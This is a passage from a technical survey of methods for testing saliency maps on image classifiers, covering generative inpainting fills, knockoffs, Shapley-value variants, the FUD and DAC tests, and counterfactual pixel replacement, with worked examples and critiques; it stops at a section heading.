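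*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) adds an inpainter, a model trained to fill holes in photographs, to three existing methods, including occlusion and LIME. Occluding a patch outside the object changed the predicted probability by 0.09 on average with a grey fill and by 0.04 with inpainting. When LIME filled regions with grey, the classifier put about a fifth of the altered images into three categories (jigsaw puzzle, maze and a kind of mushroom). With inpainting, its predictions spread almost evenly over the categories. Inpainting also improved LIME's area under the deletion curve on ImageNet from 0.136 to 0.117. The deletion test replaced pixels with zeros, so the improvement can't come from using the same fill for the map and the test.

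They also checked how well an inpainter removes an object. A classifier recognised 92.3% of 1,000 intact bird photographs, 26.4% when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they greyed it out and 8.9% when they inpainted it. But when they kept the bird and inpainted the background, the inpainter added feathers and beaks to the background. An inpainter fills a region based on what is still visible, so it removes an object well only when little of that object remains in the image.

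Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, explain that a good generator restores whatever the rest of the image predicts, so the classifier's score hardly changes and the saliency map misses pixels that the classifier used. They tried filling deleted regions with knockoffs instead, which statisticians developed for selecting variables. A knockoff is a second image that is as unrelated to the original as possible, but exchanging any set of pixels between the two must leave their joint distribution unchanged. An image made by such an exchange therefore follows the same distribution as the original.

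Popescu and colleagues tested this only on handwritten digits. Some of the maps showed which strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. But sometimes the knockoff was another typical example of the same digit, which made the map hard to interpret.

The condition also limits what knockoffs can do. If two pixels are equal in every image, they must still be equal when a knockoff replaces one of them, so the knockoff must match the original pixel. Likewise, if the rest of an image fully determines a region, the only fill that keeps the image familiar is the region's original content.

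### A husky on snow

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, and its husky logit is 8 for snow and 2 for grass, whatever animal is in the picture. Suppose also that a generator was trained on photographs in which huskies usually stand on snow. It fills a deleted background with snow with probability 0.95 if the dog remains, and with probability 0.1 if the dog is deleted too. Otherwise it fills in grass. The expected logit is then 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 7.7 with only the background deleted, and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 with both deleted.

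The table compares this generator with a fill that always puts grass in the background. It lists the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Fill | Order of deletion | Intact | One region deleted | Both deleted | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always grass | Background, then dog | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Always grass | Dog, then background | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Generated | Background, then dog | 8 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
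| Generated | Dog, then background | 8 | 8 | 2.6 | 6.65 |

The correct map deletes the background first. It scores better by 3 with the grass fill but by only 0.15 with generated content, and a small flaw in the generated snow could reverse that result. A developer who deleted only the background would see the logit fall by 0.3 and conclude that snow hardly matters. If the developer then deleted the dog, the logit would fall by 5.1, although the classifier ignores dogs, because the generator was using the dog to predict the snow.

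Chang and colleagues say that the quality of the generator limits their method, and they expect the method to improve as generative modelling advances. Better generators should produce more familiar images, but in this example they would also restore the snow more reliably.

Snow adds little information once the dog is visible, which could justify the small effect of 0.3, but this is a fact about photographs of huskies, and the test is supposed to be about the classifier. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) uses Shapley values to examine the choice between describing the data and describing the model. The conditional version fills in missing features according to the known ones, as a generator does. The interventional version draws the missing features independently of the known ones.

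For a linear model, the interventional value of feature i is w_i(x_i − μ_i), the effect of replacing the feature with its mean, μ_i. With weights (1, 2, 3), means of 0 and an input of (1, 1, 1), the values are 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 always move together, their conditional values are both 2.5, because either one can be inferred from the other. Conditional values can even be nonzero for a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, which still ranked as important under the conditional values because it correlates with the features the model did use.

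"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends interventional Shapley values for explaining a model and conditional ones for learning about the world. In one experiment, the paper ranks the features of loan applicants by each method and sets them to their means in that order. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This was guaranteed because the model's log-odds were linear, so the interventional values are exactly the changes that a mean fill produces. A simulation with gene data is more informative. It made a drug response depend on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional values found more of those genes, even though the fitted model had not used all the correlated ones.

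*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) also argues against conditional averages, partly to stop people from treating them as an improvement. According to Sarpong and Commey, risk management researchers favor them, because interventional values depend on the model's output for combinations of features that never occur. Both objections seem right. A deletion test of faithfulness needs the interventional comparison, but this requires running a neural network on images for which its output may be meaningless.

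Researchers can check how much a result depends on the generator by repeating the experiment with a different one. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects from scenes to compare how people and AI models describe them, repeated its experiment with a differently designed inpainter. The main findings held across 1,306 new images. This check can expose errors specific to one generator, but it can miss errors that both share. For example, two generators trained on similar photographs would probably both restore a deleted patch of snow.

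Judging the fills by eye is a weaker check because it doesn't show whether they resemble the network's training data. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compared four inpainting models for explaining a seal detector. Two often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills, and the researchers chose the model whose output looked most reliable.

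*Inpainting the Gaps* (Badisa and Channappayya, 2024) inpaints whole object parts, which should leave the generator fewer remnants of the deleted content to copy. This test gave higher and more consistent scores across vision transformers trained in three ways. It would not help with the husky example, because the dog would remain in the image and could still lead the generator to fill in snow.

### How FUD generates its images

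Zhu and colleagues try to stop the generator from restoring evidence. Their test, called FUD after the title of their paper, keeps the pixels that a map ranks highest and generates the rest. The classifier should stay confident for longer if the map is good. The test works as follows:

1. Keep a share of the pixels, starting with the most important, and replace the others with random noise.
2. Use a diffusion model to move the noisy picture a small step towards a realistic photograph.
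3. Reset the kept pixels to their original values, and repeat from step 2.
4. Near the end of this process, also push the generated pixels away from anything that supports the original category.
5. Run the classifier on the finished image, record its confidence, and start again with fewer pixels kept.

The update to the generated pixels, with the term from step 4 included, is

x ← x + c [∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)] + √(2c) ε.

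P(x) is how probable the image x is as a photograph, so ∇ log P(x), which the diffusion model has learned to estimate, points towards more realistic images. P(y | x) is the classifier's probability for the original category y, and subtracting its gradient makes that category less likely. c is the step size, and ε is fresh noise.

Zhu and colleagues leave out the class term at first because a classifier's gradient means little when the picture is mostly noise. In their experiments, they add it for the last 5% of the steps. The printed pseudocode reverses this condition and would apply the term early.

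The study tested 11 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It measured unfamiliarity by how well an automatic detector could separate the altered images from real ones. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered image as stranger than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 0.5 means the detector can't tell altered images from real ones.

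| Test that produced the images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD's images are the hardest to detect, but the comparison with ROAD weakens the case for using a diffusion model. ROAD fills deleted regions by averaging neighbouring pixels, a method Rong and colleagues chose partly because it needs no generative model. It still achieves nearly nine tenths of FUD's improvement on the ResNet-50 and about half on the transformer.

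FUD also gave smoother curves. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the confidence falls at every step and near 0 if there is no clear trend. Tau was higher with FUD than with the ordinary test for all 11 methods on both networks. For integrated gradients on the ResNet-50, it rose from 0.22 to 0.69.

The test takes about 4 seconds per image and map on the transformer, using 100 diffusion steps. Testing 11 methods on 1,000 images would take a little over 12 hours on one machine.

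### Realistic images and the right ranking

These measurements use an energy-based detector, which rates an image as further out of distribution when the classifier's logits are lower. Removing the husky also lowers the logits, so a fill that leaves evidence of the husky intact will tend to be rated as more in-distribution. Some of FUD's advantage may come from removing less of this evidence, although the AUROC values alone aren't enough to determine how much.

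Zhu and colleagues also report that FUD's images score best on most measures of image quality. These measures compare each altered image with the original, so a fill that restored the original exactly would score perfectly, but a deletion test using it would measure nothing. With half the pixels removed according to integrated gradients, FUD's images had a structural similarity of 0.948 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Zhu and colleagues consider it a strength that images with half or more of their pixels kept are almost indistinguishable from the originals. In a deletion test, this similarity is also a reason to suspect that the fill has restored the deleted evidence. Picard and colleagues found that an inpainting fill did not resolve the trade-off between removing information and keeping images familiar.

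The amount restored probably depends on the shape of the map. A generator can reconstruct much of a photograph from pixels scattered all over it, but has to invent most of the scene from a single compact patch. FUD may therefore favour scattered maps, the opposite of the bias that Song and colleagues found in ROAR and ROAD. A random order would be a good control, but Zhu and colleagues report scores only for the 11 methods.

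A smooth curve isn't evidence of a correct ranking, because a random order can also produce a steady fall if confidence drops as more pixels go missing. Kendall's tau depends only on whether each score is above or below another, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.9. Ordinary deletion curves are often near zero for much of their length, where tiny fluctuations can lower tau without much effect on the area under the curve.

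FUD ranks saliency methods differently from the ordinary insertion test. The method that came first in the ordinary test came tenth in FUD, and the rank correlation between the two sets of published scores is about −0.02. Both tests give high scores to maps whose top-ranked pixels keep the classifier confident, so the lack of correlation needs an explanation. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the faults of the ordinary test, which may be right, but they have no independent measure of which maps are faithful.

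### A class term that resembles an attack

Subtracting the gradient of the classifier's log-probability can also produce an adversarial image. The changes that fool the classifier can be too small to see, as in Nieradzik and colleagues' test. Because FUD's class term can act on every generated pixel, some of the drop in confidence may come from adversarial patterns rather than missing evidence.

A linear classifier shows how this could affect the ranking. If the score is Σ w_i x_i, one step of size c against its gradient changes each generated pixel by −c w_i and lowers the score by

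c w_i².

The kept pixels don't change, so keeping those with the largest weights limits the damage best, whatever their values in the image. A gradient map ranks pixels in this order, which also scores best on Nieradzik and colleagues' test.

The experiments give some reason to suspect that the class term acts as an adversarial attack on the classifier. Zhu and colleagues measured how closely the classifier's confidence followed the share of pixels kept as the diffusion model ran. The strength of this relationship stayed flat until the class term was switched on, then rose sharply. This would be expected if the term removes evidence that the generator has restored, as intended, but also if it attacks the classifier, because an attack gets stronger as it gains more pixels to alter. The two highest-ranked methods in FUD also use adversarial examples to make their maps, although other methods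 that do so ranked lower.

Zhu and colleagues don't run the test in reverse, which would keep only the unimportant pixels, partly because the class term would amplify adversarial effects. They don't make clear which network supplies the gradient. Their derivation uses the classifier under test, but their experimental settings list a separate pretrained classifier for guidance. A separate classifier would probably weaken the adversarial effects, though adversarial images made for one network often fool others. Running FUD without the class term, and again with gradients from several other networks, would show how much the ranking depends on the class term.

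The class term in FUD is also meant to handle the husky on snow. If a map wrongly highlights the dog, the generator restores the snow around it, and the term should push the background towards something less husky-like. But diffusion models usually settle the broad layout of a picture early and the details late. By the last 5% of the steps, the background may already be snow, and the term can do little except disturb its texture. Generated content has a further drawback when the model being tested is a detector of AI-generated images, because the fill is itself the kind of evidence the detector uses.

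### Painting in the runner-up

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses an image generator to add evidence for a rival category. If a classifier ranks a photograph as husky first and wolf second, the test deletes the regions that a saliency map highlights for husky and fills them using Stable Diffusion with the prompt "wolf". The map passes if the classifier then ranks wolf first. A change to any other category, such as jigsaw puzzle, counts as a failure.

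The test divides the image into patches because Stable Diffusion struggles with isolated pixels, and it replaces between 10% and 50% of the image. Beyond 50%, the generator often succeeds by adding another object. The test also needs a rival category that the generator can draw, so it keeps only the ImageNet categories for which the classifier recognises at least half of 20 generated images. For ResNet-50, this left 661 of the 1,000 categories.

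A successful change gets a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a full point. The saliency method makes a second map for "wolf", this time from the new image. The weight is the share of that map's top pixels that lie either in the repainted area or among the top pixels of the original image's wolf map. This is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the change.

Cohen and colleagues judged the test mainly by how far it separated real saliency methods from random maps. On ResNet-50, that distance averaged 0.49, compared with 0.43 for blurring and 0.26 for deleting pixels. On an AlexNet that separates cats from dogs, it averaged 0.69, compared with 0.32 for the best alternative. On a vision transformer, the test did about as well as blurring or a mean fill.

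The weight could produce much of this separation by itself. If the random maps are drawn afresh each time, the new map's top pixels fall in the accepted area only by chance. When each map selects a share p of the image, the expected weight is

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²,

which is 0.19 at 10% and 0.75 at 50%. A map that always highlights the centre would get a weight of 1 at every step, although it ignores the classifier just as completely. When Cohen and colleagues removed the weights, the scores of the saliency methods moved closer together. A fixed central blob would therefore be a more demanding control than random maps.

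Their test also ranks SmoothGrad lower than the older tests do. For convolutional networks, deletion, blurring and the mean fill all rank SmoothGrad first, while this test ranks Grad-CAM or a related method called FullGrad first. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's scattered maps do well in the older tests because removing scattered pixels makes images unfamiliar to the network. That is plausible, but scattered holes also leave less room to paint a wolf, so a map could fail because of its shape even if it highlights the right pixels.

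A pass is also ambiguous. If a map highlights an empty patch of sky and Stable Diffusion paints a wolf there, the classifier may switch to "wolf" even though the sky had nothing to do with its original answer. The weight would not detect this, because the new map for "wolf" would correctly highlight the repainted patch.

Cohen and colleagues also showed pairs of maps to 22 people, choosing images on which different methods scored higher on their test and an older one. The participants overwhelmingly chose the map that scored higher on the new test. This result supports only plausibility, though Cohen and colleagues take it as evidence of faithfulness too. The participants saw the picture, the predicted category and the maps, and could not know which pixels the classifier had used.

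## The replacement test: pixels from a source image

The replacement test takes the new pixels from a second image instead of a generator, so the classifier receives, for example, an image of a husky with a wolf's muzzle.

### Exchanging cells between two birds

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the exchange to explain a network's decisions, not to test saliency maps. The method starts with a query image I, which the network assigns to class c, and a "distractor" image I′, which it assigns to class c′. In the paper's opening example, the query shows a crested auklet and the distractor a red-faced cormorant. The method searches for the fewest exchanges that would make the network classify the auklet as a cormorant, and it selects the beak. An ordinary saliency map might highlight the auklet's crown or neck, which would be less helpful because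 the cormorant has a similar crown and neck.

The exchange happens inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a coarse grid of cells, each with its own list of feature values, before it decides on a category. If G(I) is the grid for image I, the altered grid is

G(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ G(I) + a ∘ P G(I′).

The vector a has a 1 for every cell to be replaced and a 0 for every other, and ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in a. The matrix P rearranges the distractor's cells, so that a cell from any position can go into any other. Setting every entry of a to 1 would turn the query into the distractor, so the method searches for the vector with the fewest 1s that still changes the decision.

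Goyal and colleagues make one exchange at a time because there are too many combinations to try. Their bird network has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible first exchanges. The search tries each one, keeps the exchange that most raises the log-probability of c′, and repeats until the prediction changes. A faster, gradient-based version found the same exchanges in about 80% of cases. Either version can miss two cells that only have an effect together, as in the earlier model with paired regions.

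| Images | Cells in the grid | Average exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 2.67 |
| Sanskrit characters | 16 | 1.46 |
| Birds, distractor from a similar species | 49 | 5.3 |
| Birds, distractor from a random species | 49 | 7.4 |

On artificial images with a single shape in one of nine positions, the method always found the right cells. On the bird photographs, 97% of the chosen regions lay on the bird, but the two regions in an exchange showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one example the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

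Goyal and colleagues call these explanations faithful by design because they come directly from the network. That is true of the cells, but each cell draws on much more of the photograph than one small patch. In the VGG-16 network they used for birds, each cell depends on a window 212 pixels wide, and the standard input is only 224 pixels wide. Pixels near the middle of the window count most, but replacing one cell can still bring in information from much of the distractor. The exchange therefore doesn't show that replacing the beak's pixels alone would have changed the decision. Goyal and colleagues did paste pixels from one photograph into another, but only to illustrate the result.

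They also tried the explanations as a teaching aid. Graduate students who saw the exchanged regions after each mistake later identified 78.8% of birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for students who saw Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% for those who were only told that they were wrong. With 26 students, the advantage over Grad-CAM could easily be chance. Even if it is real, an explanation can help people learn to identify birds without accurately describing how the network does it.

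### The DAC score

In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) test saliency maps by replacing pixels in the original image with pixels from a source image. The two images must line up, so the researchers generate the source with a cycle-GAN, a pair of generators that learn to translate between two classes from unpaired examples. One generator translates images from class i to class j, the other translates them back, and training penalises both if the round trip does not recover the original. This encourages the generators to preserve orientation, lighting and background.

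The test has six steps:

1. Take a real image x_R that the classifier assigns to class i, and translate it into a generated image x_C of class j.
2. Reject the pair if the classifier gives x_C a probability below 0.8 for class j.
3. Select the pixels that the saliency map scores above some threshold, and smooth the resulting mask m.
4. Copy the real pixels inside the mask into the generated image, which gives the hybrid image x_H = m·x_R + (1 − m)·x_C.
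5. Record how much the probability of class i rises, f(x_H) − f(x_C).
6. Repeat with other thresholds, plot the rise against the share of the image that the mask covers, and take the area under the curve.

This area is the DAC score, named after the paper's title. It resembles the area from an insertion test that starts from the generated image instead of a blank or blurred one. With a good map, a small mask is enough to restore class i, so a higher score is better. The score can't exceed 1, and for most pairs the practical limit is slightly lower because the rise usually can't go much beyond f(x_R) − f(x_C).

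To produce an explanation as well as a score, Eckstein and colleagues choose the mask that minimises the fraction of the image it covers minus the rise in probability it produces. Enlarging the mask by a tenth of the image therefore improves the result only if the probability rises by more than another 0.1.

The smoothing in step 3 is meant to reduce artefacts from the copying. It first fills gaps between highlighted pixels, using a window 10 pixels wide, and then blurs the edges of the mask. If a random map highlights 10% of the pixels in an image 128 pixels wide, the filling expands the mask to nearly the whole image. A pixel stays outside the filled mask only if some 10-by-10 window containing it has no highlighted pixels, which is true of fewer than 0.3% of pixels. The paper gives the blur a standard deviation of 11 pixels, which would mix the two images almost everywhere in a handwritten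 digit only 28 pixels wide. The 11 may instead be the width of the blurring window, which would make the blur much milder.

### The pixel difference as a control

Eckstein and colleagues tested five kinds of saliency map, each in two versions. The ordinary version uses only the real image. The "discriminative" version also uses the generated image as a reference. For example, gradient times input becomes

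| ∇f_j(x_C) · (x_C − x_R) |,

which is large where the two images differ and the classifier is sensitive to the difference. They also included DeepLift, which compares the activity of each neuron on an image with its activity on a reference.

The experiments used the MNIST digits and three other sets of images. Synapses contains electron microscope images of connections between neurons in the fruit fly's brain, labelled with the neurotransmitter each connection releases. A network can predict this label from the image, though human experts can't. In Disc-A, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even, and in Disc-B it depends on which of three shapes is missing.

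The table gives the DAC scores for networks of the VGG type.

| Map | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Made from both images* | | | | |
| DeepLift | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Gradient times difference | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
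| *Made from the real image only* | | | | |
| DeepLift | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| *Made without the classifier* | | | | |
| Pixel difference | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

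Every discriminative map beat its ordinary version, and the same was true on ResNets trained on MNIST and Disc-B. The most informative row is the pixel difference, a control that ranks pixels by how much they differ between the real and the generated image. The classifier was used to help choose the image pairs, through the 0.8 cut-off, but not to compute the map. The pixel difference scored 0.84 on MNIST, equal to the best discriminative map. On the ResNets, it ranked first on MNIST (0.83) and tied for first on Disc-B (0.98). It also beat every ordinary map on every combination of network and dataset.

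The comparison between discriminative and ordinary maps is therefore unfair as a test of which maps describe the classifier best. The discriminative maps, unlike the ordinary ones, were computed using the same generated image that the test uses. A map based only on where the two images differ, with no information about the classifier, scored better than all the ordinary maps.

The three-region classifier from the start shows why access to the source image matters. Its weights are (3, 1, 2). The original image has values (1, 4, 1) and scores 9, while the source image has values (1, 2, −1) and scores 3. Copying the original's regions into the source image gives these results.

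| Map | Order of copying | Rise after one, two and three regions | Area, as a share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 6, 6 | 0.72 |
| Pixel difference | 2, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 1 (a tie) | 2, 6, 6 or 4, 6, 6 | 0.61 or 0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 6 | 0.39 |

Gradient times input ranks region 1 second. That ranking is correct relative to black, but region 1 is the same in both images, so replacing it changes nothing and the test penalizes the map for the wasted area. Gradient times difference computes exactly the effects that the test measures, so no other map can beat it for a linear classifier. An occlusion map has the same advantage in a deletion test with a matching fill.

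Some of the datasets depend on class differences that an ordinary map can't show. No single triangle makes the number of triangles odd, and a map of one image can't highlight the details of a shape that the image doesn't contain. Eckstein and colleagues built these datasets to expose such failures, and they admit that it is unclear what an ordinary map should highlight in Disc-A. A low score there means that the map doesn't explain the difference between two classes, which is a limitation for someone who wants that explanation, but it isn't evidence that the map is wrong about the classifier.

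It is fairer to compare the discriminative maps with the pixel difference, since both use the same two images. On Synapses, DeepLift beats the pixel difference by 0.16 and integrated gradients beats it by 0.12. Gradient times difference and guided Grad-CAM beat it by only 0.02, and Grad-CAM does slightly worse. On the other VGG datasets, no map beats it by more than 0.05. So the evidence that using the classifier helps comes mainly from two methods on one dataset.

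Synapses is also the dataset where one would most expect it to help. If a generator changes only a few strokes of a digit, nearly every changed pixel matters, and a map only needs to find the changes. Generated synapses differ from the originals in more complicated ways, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The control also helps identify unsuitable image pairs, because a high score for the pixel difference means the pair is too easy to distinguish good maps from bad ones. One could also multiply each ordinary map by the pixel difference before testing it. All the maps would then include information about where the images differ, and any remaining gap in their scores would have to come from what they capture about the classifier.

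Random maps are a much weaker control. They scored between 0.41 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 that a straight line from no rise to a full rise would give. Smoothing may explain this. If Eckstein and colleagues measured each mask's size after smoothing, a random mask would jump from very small to almost the whole image, leaving few points on the curve in between. Even so, some ordinary maps did worse than random. Grad-CAM scored 0.28 on Synapses, and integrated gradients scored 0.26 on Disc-B with the ResNets. One discriminative map, Grad-CAM on MNIST, also scored slightly below random on the ResNet, at 0.44 against 0.46.

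### Where the source image comes from

Goyal and colleagues use a real photograph of another class, which is easy to find and doesn't require training a generator. But two photographs of birds rarely line up. If one bird faces left and the other faces right, the pixels where the first bird has its beak may show the second bird's tail, or the sky, so the method lets any cell go to any position. Eckstein and colleagues argue that real source images can also cause more artefacts in the replacement.

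The result also depends on which distractor photograph the experimenter picks. When Goyal and colleagues swapped the distractor for another image of the same species, the most important location in the query agreed 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they switched to a different species. Lower agreement across species is expected, because "why not a cormorant?" and "why not a gull?" should have different answers. But even when the species, and therefore the question, stayed the same, changing the photograph changed the answer 22% of the time.

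Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, reduce this dependence by searching several distractor images of the same class at once. They also discourage exchanges between different body parts, such as a wing for a head. A separate network estimates how likely two cells are to show the same part, and the search maximises

log(probability of c′) + 0.4 · log(similarity of the two cells).

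To save time, the method runs the classifier's last layers only on the 10% of cell pairs that look most alike. Its explanations are 27% more consistent about body parts than an earlier method's, and the search is about ten times as fast.

They say that the explanations remain faithful because the similarity term does not affect the classifier's predictions for the altered images, but the term does affect which exchange the search selects. If a classifier responds to a head where a wing should be, the search will tend to select a more sensible exchange, and the explanation won't show that weakness. This makes the explanations more useful for teaching people about birds but less useful for auditing the classifier.

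A generated source image solves the problem of alignment, but the result then depends on what the generator changes. The classifier from the previous section uses only the background to recognise a husky. If a generator turns the dog into a wolf and leaves the snow, that classifier still predicts "husky" and the 0.8 cut-off removes the pair. The cut-off helps less when a classifier uses two cues. Suppose it relies on both the snow and the muzzle, and a new muzzle is enough to raise the "wolf" score to 0.85. The pair passes, but the snow is the same in both images, so a map gets no credit for correctly marking the snow.

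Generators can also change too much. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) addresses this by making a first version of the counterfactual image, turning the pixel difference into a mask that keeps the places that changed most, and using an inpainter to restore everything else to the original. The method assumes that large changes are the important ones. That assumption worked poorly on Synapses but may work better here, because the first version is made by working directly against the classifier, whereas a cycle-GAN learns only from examples of the two classes. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) alters a generative model's compact representation of the image and describes the result by named attributes. These may be easier to read than a mask, but they have no locations, so they can't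 be used to score a heatmap.

Training time also limits the cycle-GAN approach, which needs a separate model for every pair of classes, or 45 for the ten digits. Eckstein and colleagues trained 64 models at about five days each, or roughly 320 days on a single graphics card. Covering the 1,000 ImageNet categories would take 499,500 models. The two classes must also look fairly similar, since a cycle-GAN is unlikely to turn a mouse into a convincing tree. And because the test drops every image that the generator fails to translate, the average score describes only the images that were easy to translate.

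The best-aligned source image for an edited photograph is the original. Kuturin and colleagues have 368 cases, each with the original, the edited version and a mask of the area the editing tool was supposed to change. They mention replacement with source pixels as an alternative to deletion, although their main comparison of heatmaps fills regions with a blur. In principle, the two versions differ only where the tool was applied, so copying the original pixels back should undo the edit and change nothing else.

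The tools also change pixels outside the requested area. For the images made with one tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask, compared with 0.19% for another. This is a serious problem for a localisation score, but a replacement test doesn't need the mask, because the original photograph supplies a pixel for every position. This kind of source suits only a narrow range of questions. It can show which part of an edit a detector responds to, but not why a classifier labels an unedited photograph as a husky.

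### Which way to copy

Goyal and colleagues copy pixels from the source image into the original, while Eckstein and colleagues copy the original's pixels into the generated source image. When only a single region is copied, the two directions can give opposite results. Suppose, for example, that a classifier uses two cues, both present in the original and absent from the source image, and that its score is either 0 or 1.

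| The classifier requires | Original's cue 1 copied into the source image | Source's version of cue 1 copied into the original |
|---|---|---|
| Either cue | Score rises from 0 to 1 | Score stays at 1 |
| Both cues | Score stays at 0 | Score falls from 1 to 0 |

Copying a region of the original into the source image shows whether that region is enough to produce the class. Copying source pixels over the region in the original shows whether the classifier still predicts the class without it. Someone who asks which part of the picture "made" it a husky could mean either, so a report of a replacement test should say which image the pixels were copied into.

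As with insertion and deletion, reversing both the direction of copying and the order of the regions produces the same hybrid images. With smoothing, the images no longer match, because filling the gaps in a mask gives a different result from filling the gaps in its complement.

The direction also determines what the image looks like when the mask is small. In the DAC test, the image is almost entirely generated, with a small real patch, so any flaws in the generated image remain. In the other direction, the image is a real photograph with one small change, which is closer to what most people want from an explanation.

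### Later work on synapses

The clearest later uses of replacement come from the group that devised the DAC score, which uses it more to find explanations than to compare saliency maps. The software page for the next version, *DAPI*, adds photographs of horses and zebras, apples and oranges, and summer and winter scenes. In each pair, one class can plausibly turn into the other, as a cycle-GAN requires. The page also includes code to score the method of Goyal and colleagues with the same test.

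The most substantial application is Eckstein, Bates and colleagues' *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024). The researchers had trained a network to recognise six neurotransmitters, with 87% accuracy on individual synapses, and wanted to know whether it used real features of the synapse or an irrelevant clue. Ordinary saliency maps highlighted areas too large and too variable to interpret. The researchers instead used generated source images and a version of DeepLift, and found at least one visible difference between every pair of neurotransmitters.

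They accepted a difference only if it appeared in both directions of translation. For example, when the generator turned a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine synapse, the cleft (the gap between the two neurons) became brighter, and in the reverse translation it became darker. They then measured the features in 222 real synapse images, without knowing which neurotransmitter the network had predicted. Acetylcholine synapses had brighter clefts than the other two types they measured, and glutamate synapses had larger vesicles than GABA synapses.

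This check rules out the possibility that the generator invented the differences. It is weaker evidence about the network. The hybrid images show that the network responds to the pixels in a certain region, but copying a cleft changes its shape and texture along with its brightness. The researchers judged by eye that brightness was what mattered. Changing only the brightness of the cleft in real images would test that directly.

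The group's current method, QuAC, copies generated pixels into the real image. Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?* explains that the generator is a StarGAN, which can handle many classes, so QuAC doesn't need a separate model for each pair of classes. For each saliency method, QuAC tries 100 thresholds and looks for the smallest mask with the largest effect on the classifier. According to the software guide, Funke Lab's *So you've decided to use QuAC…*, users can also choose the best saliency method separately for each image. That makes sense for finding a clear explanation, but the score used to select a map is not an independent test of it, and the average score of the selected maps will look better than any single method's.

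Funke Lab also used QuAC to study one of the classifier's mistakes. Kenyon cells, which help the fly process smells, release acetylcholine, but the classifier nearly always labels their synapses as dopamine. The researchers translated these images back to acetylcholine and examined 100 of the highest-scoring explanations. Several changes were common, and three matched differences they had already found between acetylcholine and dopamine synapses that the classifier labels correctly. This suggests that the classifier was applying its usual criteria to cells that actually look unusual. One change was in the length of the cleft, which in flies is related to how many neurons receive the signal. Biologists can count those neurons in the existing wiring diagram of the fly brain, so they can check this explanation without using the generator or the classifier.

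## The distribution shift that replacement introduces

Eckstein and colleagues present replacement as a way to avoid the unfamiliar images of the deletion test, because it exchanges features for their counterparts in a source image instead of removing them. The original and source images should both be familiar to the classifier if the source is a photograph or a good imitation of one. But the test records scores for hybrids of the two, which can be unfamiliar even when both images are familiar. If we divide the images into 16 regions and take each region from one or the other, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, all but two of which are hybrids.

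How far the hybrids stray depends on how much a region has to do with its surroundings. Let x_S be the contents of region S and x_T the contents of everything else. In real photographs these vary together, with a joint distribution p(x_S, x_T). If the source is a photograph chosen at random, the hybrid combines two unrelated draws, so its distribution is p(x_S) p(x_T). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is then

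Σ p(x_S, x_T) log [ p(x_S, x_T) / (p(x_S) p(x_T)) ] = I(x_S; x_T),

which is the mutual information between the region and its surroundings. It is zero only if a region tells us nothing about what surrounds it. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, with (1, 1) and (0, 0) equally common, it is 1 bit, and half of all hybrids are combinations that never occur.

Better pasting can't remove this shift, because the test deliberately breaks the link between a region and its surroundings. A husky's muzzle, for example, usually appears with a husky's ears, and replacement separates them. Interventional Shapley values also draw a region's contents independently of its surroundings, because an experimenter can only tell apart two features that always occur together by separating them. Generating the source image from the original reduces the shift, since the pose, lighting and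 background carry over, but doesn't eliminate it.

### How hybrids go wrong

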